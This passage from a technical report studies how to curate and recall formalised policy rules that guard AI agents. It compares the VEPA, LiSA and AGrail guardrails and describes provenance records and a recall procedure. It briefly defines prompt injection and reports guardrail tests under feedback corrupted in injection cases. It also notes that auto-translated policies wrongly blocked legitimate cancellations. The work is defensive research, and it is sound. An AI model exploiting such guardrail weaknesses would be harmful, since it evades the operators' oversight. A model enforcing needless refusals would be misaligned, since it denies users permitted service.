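The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%. With no contradictions, the median is

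1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)),

which first falls below 0.05 at *s* = 13. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases. A rule with 20 supporting cases would therefore lose its authority after a single contradiction and stay inactive until it had about 12 more.

This standard is fairly loose, because when the median is exactly 5%, the true error rate is as likely to be above 5% as below it. The count may also include cases that the language model used to devise the rule, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge can make the rule look more reliable than it is.

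*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier guardrail that uses a similar method for rules in ordinary language. It turns reported mistakes into broad rules and gives the relevant ones to a language model as advice. It uses a broad rule only if there is at least a 95% probability that the rule's accuracy exceeds 55%, again judging by the rule's supporting and contradicting cases. The requirements compare as follows.

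| Contradicting cases | Supporting cases for LiSA | Supporting cases for VEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | about 7 | about 32 |
| 2 | about 9 | about 51 |

LiSA can accept less evidence than VEPA because the language model may disregard LiSA's advice, whereas nothing overrides an active rule in VEPA. LiSA also writes narrower "local" rules where similar cases have opposite answers. For example, sharing information with a colleague may be fine for routine coordination, but not if it concerns a client's insurance and the colleague has no need to know. Local rules are exempt from the evidence test, which could suppress the exceptions they describe.

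*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) relies on language models' judgement instead of counting cases. Its guardrail keeps a checklist for each kind of action. For example, before an agent moves a file, one check tests whether the move would overwrite another file. One model revises, merges or adds checks, and a second deletes any that it considers redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate actions. In tests on an agent operating a computer, AGrail stopped every *prompt injection* (an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads) and let through about 96% of harmless actions. However, one misjudgement by the second model can remove a good check.

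### How the gates performed with wrong feedback

Nguyen and colleagues compared the three systems on 3,293 cases of recorded agent behaviour from three collections. Each system started without any rules and, after each round, normally learned the right answer for half the cases. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over "allow" and "refuse" decisions, where 1 is perfect.

| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
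|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% of answers reversed at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 10% corrupted, all in prompt-injection cases | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

VEPA had the highest score each time, but random errors lowered its score by five points, compared with four for LiSA and one for AGrail. The first two rows include only actions that VEPA's active rules covered. By the last round of separate tests on the three collections, those rules covered 80% to 89% of actions. VEPA still did best overall when a language model decided the remaining actions.

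After the updates, VEPA also made fewer mistakes on cases that all the compared methods had previously decided correctly. Its error rate on these cases was 3.8%, compared with 7.5% for AGrail and 8.5% for LiSA.

The formal checks contributed more to VEPA's final score than the wait for evidence did. Removing the checks lowered the score by 0.13, while activating every checked rule immediately lowered it by only 0.03. Waiting for evidence therefore improved the score, even though it kept some rules out of use and any action that no active rule covered counted as a mistake.

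LiSA's experiments suggest that evidence counts are most useful when feedback is unreliable. With correct feedback, removing the evidence test lowered the score only from 0.962 to 0.959. With 20% of the reported answers reversed, removing it lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. A simpler test based on the percentage of supporting cases scored 0.883, because it rates a rule with one success and no failures as highly as a rule with fifty successes and no failures.

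Random errors tend to contradict one another, so enough feedback can outweigh them. People's misunderstandings are often more consistent. A privacy officer who wrongly believes contractors are insiders will approve every message to them, and each approval will count as evidence for the wrong rule. The prompt-injection test comes closer to this because it concentrated the errors in one kind of case, but most of the feedback was still right.

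### The customer-data entry at each gate

Suppose the company expresses its current practice as two rules of the kind VEPA uses:

```
refuse  if  data = customer and consent = none
        and domain = unlisted
allow   if  data = customer and domain = listed
```

Both rules contain the contractor flaw, but they pass the conflict test because a domain cannot be listed and unlisted at once.

The result of the regression test depends on who decided the past cases. If the company treats its log of delivered messages as correct, a repaired rule that stops messages to contractors will appear to cause regressions, and the test would favour keeping the flawed rule. If a privacy officer has marked those messages as unlawful, they count as failures that the next update should repair.

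Evidence would not stop the `refuse` rule either. It applies only to recipients with outside addresses, and refusing those messages is right in almost every case, so the rule could collect 13 supporting cases and become active. It ought to cover contractors with company addresses too, but messages to them fall outside its scope and never count against it.

Suppose the privacy officer labels 100 messages sent under the `allow` rule, and two of them went to contractors without consent. Those two contradict the rule, but the other 98 support it, well above the 51 or so that it needs. The rule becomes active even if every label is right, because VEPA tolerates an error rate of up to 5%. That may be reasonable for scattered mistakes, but here the rule is wrong about every message sent to a contractor without consent.

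LiSA might do better if the two messages led it to write a local rule about contractors. VEPA could also add such a rule if its records showed whether a recipient was an employee or a contractor. But VEPA's fields and values stay fixed during use, so if the records contain only the e-mail domain, no new rule can distinguish the two groups.

By contrast, the test statement about a contractor would expose the flaw before anyone used the rule. When a norm has serious consequences, it makes sense to require the rule to pass every such test, however good its average record.

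### Correcting and retiring entries

A corrected entry needs new approval, because the earlier checks applied to a different formula. When VEPA rewrites a rule, the new version does not keep the old one's counts, and the program tests it against all past cases in its new scope. After each simulated day, LiSA rebuilds its broad rules from the accumulated reports and keeps the evidence from a rule's use only if the rule's wording stays the same.

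A company that repaired `External` could likewise withdraw the approval of every entry that calls it until the tests had run again. Formal Conjectures, by contrast, has frozen releases that its maintainers never change, and they put corrections in the next release. This lets researchers compare results on the same problems, but anyone who keeps using an old release also keeps its errors. Keeping old errors is acceptable in a benchmark but dangerous in a rule that decides who sees a patient's record.

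An entry can be retired without being erased. When VEPA withdraws a rule's authority, it keeps the rule and continues to count evidence, so the rule can return if the contradictions prove rare. A company could hide a retired entry from searches but show it, with the reason for its withdrawal, to any engineer who submits the same formula again. If the company deleted the domain test, the next engineer could easily reinvent it.

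### What strict curation costs

Strict admission leaves engineers with fewer entries to reuse. In VEPA's tests, the set of active rules stayed much smaller than the set that had passed the formal checks. Engineers who find nothing suitable have to write their own formalisation.

Checking also takes time. For the translation competition, each annotator took roughly a week to label about 3,000 entries, or about a minute of working time per entry. A reviewer who has to look up definitions and exceptions would need far longer, so a company may have to reserve its most thorough checks for the entries with the most users or the most serious consequences.

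Evidence requirements are a particular problem for rare rules. Suppose the hospital's rule for sending unconscious patients' records applies four times a year, and the privacy officer reviews half of those cases. Under VEPA's standard, the rule would become active after

13 / (4 × 0.5) = 6.5 years,

and a single wrong label would extend that to about 16 years. Even LiSA's lower standard would take two and a half years. It would be safer to let a doctor and a privacy officer approve such a rule after working through invented cases, and to use evidence counts for common actions.

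Under the conflict test, VEPA would reject having both a general ban on sending records and a separate permission to send them in emergencies, so the engineer has to write the exception into the ban, as at the hospital. Laws and company policies often have many exceptions, and a rule that includes every one becomes long and hard to review.

Consistency checks can also favour whichever rule entered the store first. If an engineer submits a correct rule that refuses messages to contractors, it will conflict with the old rule that allows messages to any company address. A store that rejects every conflicting new rule would keep the old one. VEPA can change or delete the old rule in the same update, but it still needs labelled cases to show that the change is an improvement. In a store of norms, someone who can read the policy should review both conflicting entries without favouring the older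 one.

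## Recording where each formalisation came from and recalling it

When two entries conflict, it helps the reviewer choosing between them to know who wrote each one, which version of the policy each author was reading, and whether one author copied from the other. A company needs the same information when an approved entry turns out to be wrong, because it must then find every rule that inherited the error and every system that enforces one of those rules.

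### What an entry should record

The table lists the fields an entry needs and the problem each one addresses. The last column gives the closest equivalent in LISA's *TMX 1.4b Specification* (2005), an industry association's format for moving translation memories between programs.

| Field | Problem it addresses | Closest equivalent in TMX |
|---|---|---|
| Exact source text and its version | The policy changes after approval | Source text and dates, but no document version |
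| Definitions and exceptions relied on | Context loss | None, except a free-text note |
| Author, including any AI model | One author or model keeps making the same mistake | Creator, last editor, program and its version |
| Checks passed, and who approved | A check later proves unreliable | None |
| Approved scope | Someone reuses the entry where its assumptions fail | Labels such as "domain", which each program defines for itself |
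| Parent entries | Inherited errors | None |
| Systems using the entry | A faulty rule stays in service | Number of uses and date of the last one |

The author field is useful even when nobody has copied anything. If a company finds that one version of a language model regularly defines outsiders by their e-mail addresses, it can look up every entry that version wrote. Similarly, if the company discovers a fault in its solver, it can re-check only the entries that the solver approved.

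TMX is better at recording who wrote a translation than where people used it. In a sample entry from the specification, a user called BobW created the French translation on 9 March 1997, and ManonD changed it five days later. The entry also lists its origin as machine translation and its usage count as two. If ManonD's change was a mistake, nobody could tell from this record which documents to correct. TMX also names only the most recent editor and makes all these fields optional. Two entries can have the same identifier, so a program could not safely use the identifier as a link to a parent.

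*XLIFF Version 2.2. Part 2* (2025), from the standards body OASIS, describes a newer format for texts being translated. It can store suggestions next to each new segment, along with each suggestion's origin, match score and type, such as an ordinary memory match, a match with the same context, or machine translation. This is closer to a record of parents, because it shows what was available when the translator wrote the new text. But in the specification's example, which has two suggestions scoring 74 and 66, nothing shows whether the translator used either. A company could record that in the format's section for custom metadata.

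### Tying each rule to a clause

Researchers on legal software have long argued that a program's rules should closely match the legal text they formalise. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, call this *isomorphism*. Each part of the program corresponds to an identifiable part of the source, and the program keeps the source's structure instead of merging several clauses into one efficient rule. When legislators amend a section, maintainers know which rules to change.

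An isomorphic version of the customer-data rule might look like this:

```
Clause 7.1  "Staff may not send customer data outside the
             company without the customer's consent."
    Deny(a)      if  CustomerData(a) and External(recipient(a))
                     and not ConsentRecorded(a)

Clause 2.3  "Contractors are outside the company."
    External(r)  if  Contractor(r)
```

This layout would have exposed the contractor flaw. There would have been no clause to put the original domain test under, and clause 2.3 would have had no rule beneath it. A reviewer could have noticed both gaps without understanding the formulas.

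Exceptions make isomorphism difficult. The hospital's permission to send an unconscious patient's record comes from a different clause than the general ban. Once the engineer writes the exception into the ban, one rule has two sources, and an amendment to either clause may require changing that rule.

*Catala* (2021), by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, describes a programming language for legislation in which each file contains the text of the law, with the code for each article directly below it. A programmer can write the general rule under one article and mark the code under another as an exception to it, and the language determines which applies. Lawyers and programmers can therefore go through a statute together, article by article. When the team formalised French family benefits in Catala, it found a bug in the government's implementation.

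Palumbo and colleagues automate part of this for AI agents. Their translation system splits a policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition for allowing, refusing or changing an action. Every Datalog rule must be labelled with the requirement it comes from, and a program checks for any requirement or rule that lacks a counterpart. Later steps compare a back-translation of each rule with its requirement, and the policy's decisions with those of a language model on recorded conversations.

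They ran the system five times on an airline's customer-service policy and tested each translated policy on three tasks, with five trials per task. The agent completed 89% of the trials on average with the translated policies, compared with 100% with a policy written by hand. In seven of the eight failures, the translated policy blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main mistake was requiring an accepted reason for every cancellation, when the airline required one only from customers relying on travel insurance.

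Every rule in those policies was linked to a requirement, so the links could not reveal the mistake. The recorded conversations did not reveal it either. The language model classified all three attempted cancellations in them as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched its classifications.

Clause links are best at finding omissions, but they can do so only if the numbered list is complete. Clause 2.3 does not allow or refuse anything by itself, so a system that lists only conditions on actions could leave it out. The contractor flaw would then pass the check in both directions. For norms, the list should therefore include definitions.

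### A recall procedure

Suppose a privacy officer discovers that the customer-data rule lets messages through to contractors. The company could respond as follows:

1. Follow the parent links back from the faulty entry to the oldest entry with the same flaw.
2. List that entry and everything derived from it, directly or indirectly.
3. Hide the listed entries from searches, and warn the owner of every system that uses one.
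4. Check each entry against its own norm, definitions and exceptions.
5. Restore the entries that pass. Correct the others and have someone approve them again.
6. Send each owner the result, and keep the case open until the system runs a correct version.

A program can do the second step with a simple loop:

```
affected = {oldest faulty entry}
repeat
    add every entry that names an affected entry as a parent
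until there is nothing new to add
```

In this example, the flaw began in the customer-data entry. The support assistant's team copied that entry for its norm on customer records, and the sales department then copied the support team's version for its norm on client lists. The support team later noticed the problem and replaced the domain test with a check of employment records, but did not tell anyone else.

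```
Entries:  customer data  →  customer records  →  client lists
               ↓                   ↓                  ↓
Systems:  e-mail filter     support assistant    sales software
```

The loop first adds the customer-records entry and then the client-lists entry. The results of the recall are below.

| Entry | Result of the check | What the system's owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Wrong | Installs the corrected rule in the e-mail filter |
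| Customer records | Right since the support team's repair | Confirms that the assistant runs the repaired version |
| Client lists | Wrong, because sales copied it before the repair | Installs the corrected rule in the sales software |

The recall should continue past the customer-records entry, even though that entry is now correct, because the client-lists entry comes from an earlier version of it. A parent link should therefore name the version as well as the entry. The owner of the support assistant should also check the copy it is running, since a repair in the store does not change that copy.

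The fourth step cannot be done by pasting the corrected definition everywhere. The sales norm forbids sharing client lists with "other firms", so someone has to decide whether a self-employed contractor is a firm. At a company like the software firm, the domain test might even be right as it stands.

Corrections can take weeks, and the faulty rules remain in force until the owners replace them. Meanwhile, the e-mail filter could hold any customer data addressed to a contractor until a person reviews it. Some states did something similar when they reviewed household members by hand while repairing their Medicaid systems.

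The same loop works when a policy changes. If the company amends clause 2.3, the search starts from every entry that lists this clause among its definitions.

### When a link is missing

Suppose the support engineer had pasted the formula from a colleague's message instead of the store, and the customer-records entry named no parent. The recall would find the customer-data entry, correct the e-mail filter and finish. The client-lists entry would keep the flaw, and the sales software would still send lists to contractors. The results would look complete, because an entry with a missing parent looks the same as one an engineer wrote from scratch.

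A missing link to a system causes a different failure. If the client-lists entry did not name the sales software, the company would correct the entry but would not tell the people who run the faulty copy.

Small gaps in the records add up over several generations of copying. To reach the sales software from the customer-data entry, the recall needs two parent links and one link to a system. If people record each link 90% of the time, independently, the chance that all three exist is

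0.9³ ≈ 73%.

For a system that uses an entry five copies away from the original, it is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

Programs should record parents automatically when an engineer copies an entry. This is harder when a language model saw several entries as examples, because nobody can be sure which of them influenced the result. Palumbo and colleagues face a similar problem when they track what has influenced an agent's actions. They treat each message from the model as dependent on every message it had received. An unnecessary link can make their system block too much, but a missing link hides something the policy needed to take into account.

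A store could follow the same principle and record every entry in the model's instructions as a parent of the new formalisation. This would make recalls larger. If each entry serves as an example for four new ones, a flawed entry has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 descendants to check after three generations, and many may never have contained the flaw. Running the case that exposed the error, a contractor with a company address, on all 84 would show which to read first. Running it on every other rule about outsiders can also find copies of the error that have no recorded link.

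### Translators with and without provenance

The records might also prevent errors if people look at them before reusing an entry. Translation researchers have tested a simple kind of provenance that shows whether a suggestion comes from a translation memory or machine translation, and how closely its source text matches the new text.

*Knowledge of Provenance and its Effects on Translation Performance* (Teixeira, 2011) reports a pilot experiment in which two professionals translated two texts of about 500 words from English into Spanish. They could see the provenance information and the differences between the old and new source sentences for one text, but only a ready-made translation to edit for the other. The table gives their speeds in words per hour, including time spent revising their own work.

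| | With provenance | Without provenance |
|---|---|---|
| First translator, exact matches | 1,895 | 749 |
| First translator, whole text | 847 | 805 |
| Second translator, exact matches | 1,323 | 854 |
| Second translator, whole text | 748 | 790 |

Both translators were much faster on exact matches when they knew the matches were exact, but their overall speeds hardly changed. The two reviewers rated the first translator's work higher with provenance and the second's higher without it, and Teixeira considered the grading too unreliable to show which was better. The exact matches came from a translation that the client had approved, so spending less time on them probably did little harm. If the translation memory had contained errors, spending less time on exact matches would have let them through.

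The larger study, Teixeira's *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation*, involved ten professional translators at a small company in Barcelona. They averaged about 3.4 error points per 100 words with provenance and 3.5 without it, but nearly all believed they made the fewest errors with it. The conditions also differed in how the suggestions were presented. The text without provenance arrived already translated, whereas the translators had to insert each suggestion themselves when provenance was shown.

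The translators' comments explain why provenance may not reduce errors. One said that when working fast, "you don't even look at" a 100% match. Another said that people naturally trust the parts the program shows as unchanged. The researchers had planted no errors in this memory, so the study does not show how many wrong exact matches the translators would have accepted.

Teixeira's doctoral thesis, *The impact of metadata on translator performance*, also used ten professionals and found that provenance changed how fast they worked and how much they typed, and that the effects varied with the kind of suggestion. Morado Vázquez tested 33 professionals in *An empirical study on the influence of translation suggestions’ provenance metadata* (2012). Most of them preferred a translation memory with provenance information, and half could name a case where it had helped. The groups with a memory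 were faster and produced better translations than the group without one, but this comparison doesn't show whether the provenance information contributed.

None of these labels gave translators a specific warning such as "the hospital's policy defines this word differently". No one has tested whether engineers would act on one.

### Agents that can check where a lesson came from

Research on AI agents provides more direct evidence that links can help. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes WikiTrace, a memory in which each lesson links to a summary of the task it came from and to the full record of what the agent did. The researchers compared it with a memory that held the same lessons without the links.

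A link from a stored rule to the record it came from can expose an error in the rule. In one example, an agent with a different memory system was playing a text-based household game and had to look at a vase under a lamp. According to a stored rule, such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. The agent followed the rule and failed. A reader could have found the error in the record of one of the earlier games behind the rule, where the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, but the game ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

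The researchers tested the memories on household tasks, science experiments, crafting, customer service and everyday tasks with apps. Among tasks that the agent had solved without any memory in at least two of three attempts, it failed an average of 6.5% when given lessons without links and 4.5% when given lessons with them. It failed 9.7% when it tried again with no memory, so some of these failures happen by chance.

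A language model then compared each of 355 failed runs from five memory systems with a successful run to look for the cause of the failure. The agent had solved all of these tasks in all three attempts without memory.

| Cause of failure | All five systems | Same lessons, no links | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| A sound lesson did not apply to this task | 41 | 11 | 6 |
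| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No connection with memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

The links reduced failures due to wrong or inapplicable lessons from 26 to 13, as one would expect, but did not reduce misuse. The numbers in the last two columns are small, and the classification depends on the agent's written account of its reasoning, which may not give the real cause of the failure.

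The two kinds of lesson that improved have close parallels in a store of norms. The customer-data entry was wrong from the start, which an engineer could discover by following a link to the privacy policy. The software firm's formula was sound but did not apply to the hospital, and an engineer could find this out from a record of the firm's definitions. Both checks would still be harder than the agent's task, because a game record shows plainly what happened, while a policy needs interpretation.

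The improvement also required more than the links. The WikiTrace agent had instructions to open the source when a lesson lacked detail, came from a failed task or conflicted with another lesson, and to open it again whenever an action failed. The agent without links had no such instructions. Using WikiTrace cost 17% more per task.

### Records that nobody opens

Even with those instructions, the agent often didn't open the sources. In the three text-based task sets, it opened at least one in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. When it did, what it read changed its plan 43% of the time. WikiTrace outperformed the memory without links by 10.4 points when the agent opened a source because of a problem or a doubt, and by 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The agent chose when to look, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of task involved.

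The record is unlikely to help with permissive errors like the contractor flaw, because nothing prompts anyone to open it. It would be safer for a program to compare the recorded definitions with the new organisation's own and withhold the formula until someone has dealt with the differences.

A reader who opens the record may still miss the mistake. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* notes that a link lets an agent check a lesson but does not verify it, and the summaries in WikiTrace may misinterpret what happened. A complete record can also make a bad entry look reliable. The customer-data entry could accurately list its clause, its author, two approvers and a successful solver check, and still let data go to contractors.

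### Examples absorbed in training

If the company trains a language model on its approved entries, as Beg and colleagues plan to do with corrected specifications, nothing links the model's output to the entries it learned from. The model may then define outsiders by e-mail domain without retrieving any entry. Its new entry would correctly list no parents, so the recall loop would never reach it. Deleting the old entries would not help, just as deleting a rule does not help when an agent can infer it again from its past decisions.

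The best available substitute is a record of which version of the store each model was trained on. After finding the contractor flaw, the company could list the models whose training data contained it and re-check everything those models had written about outsiders. Many of the re-checked entries would never have had the flaw. The re-check would also miss errors in a model from an outside supplier, because the company usually cannot inspect that model's training data.
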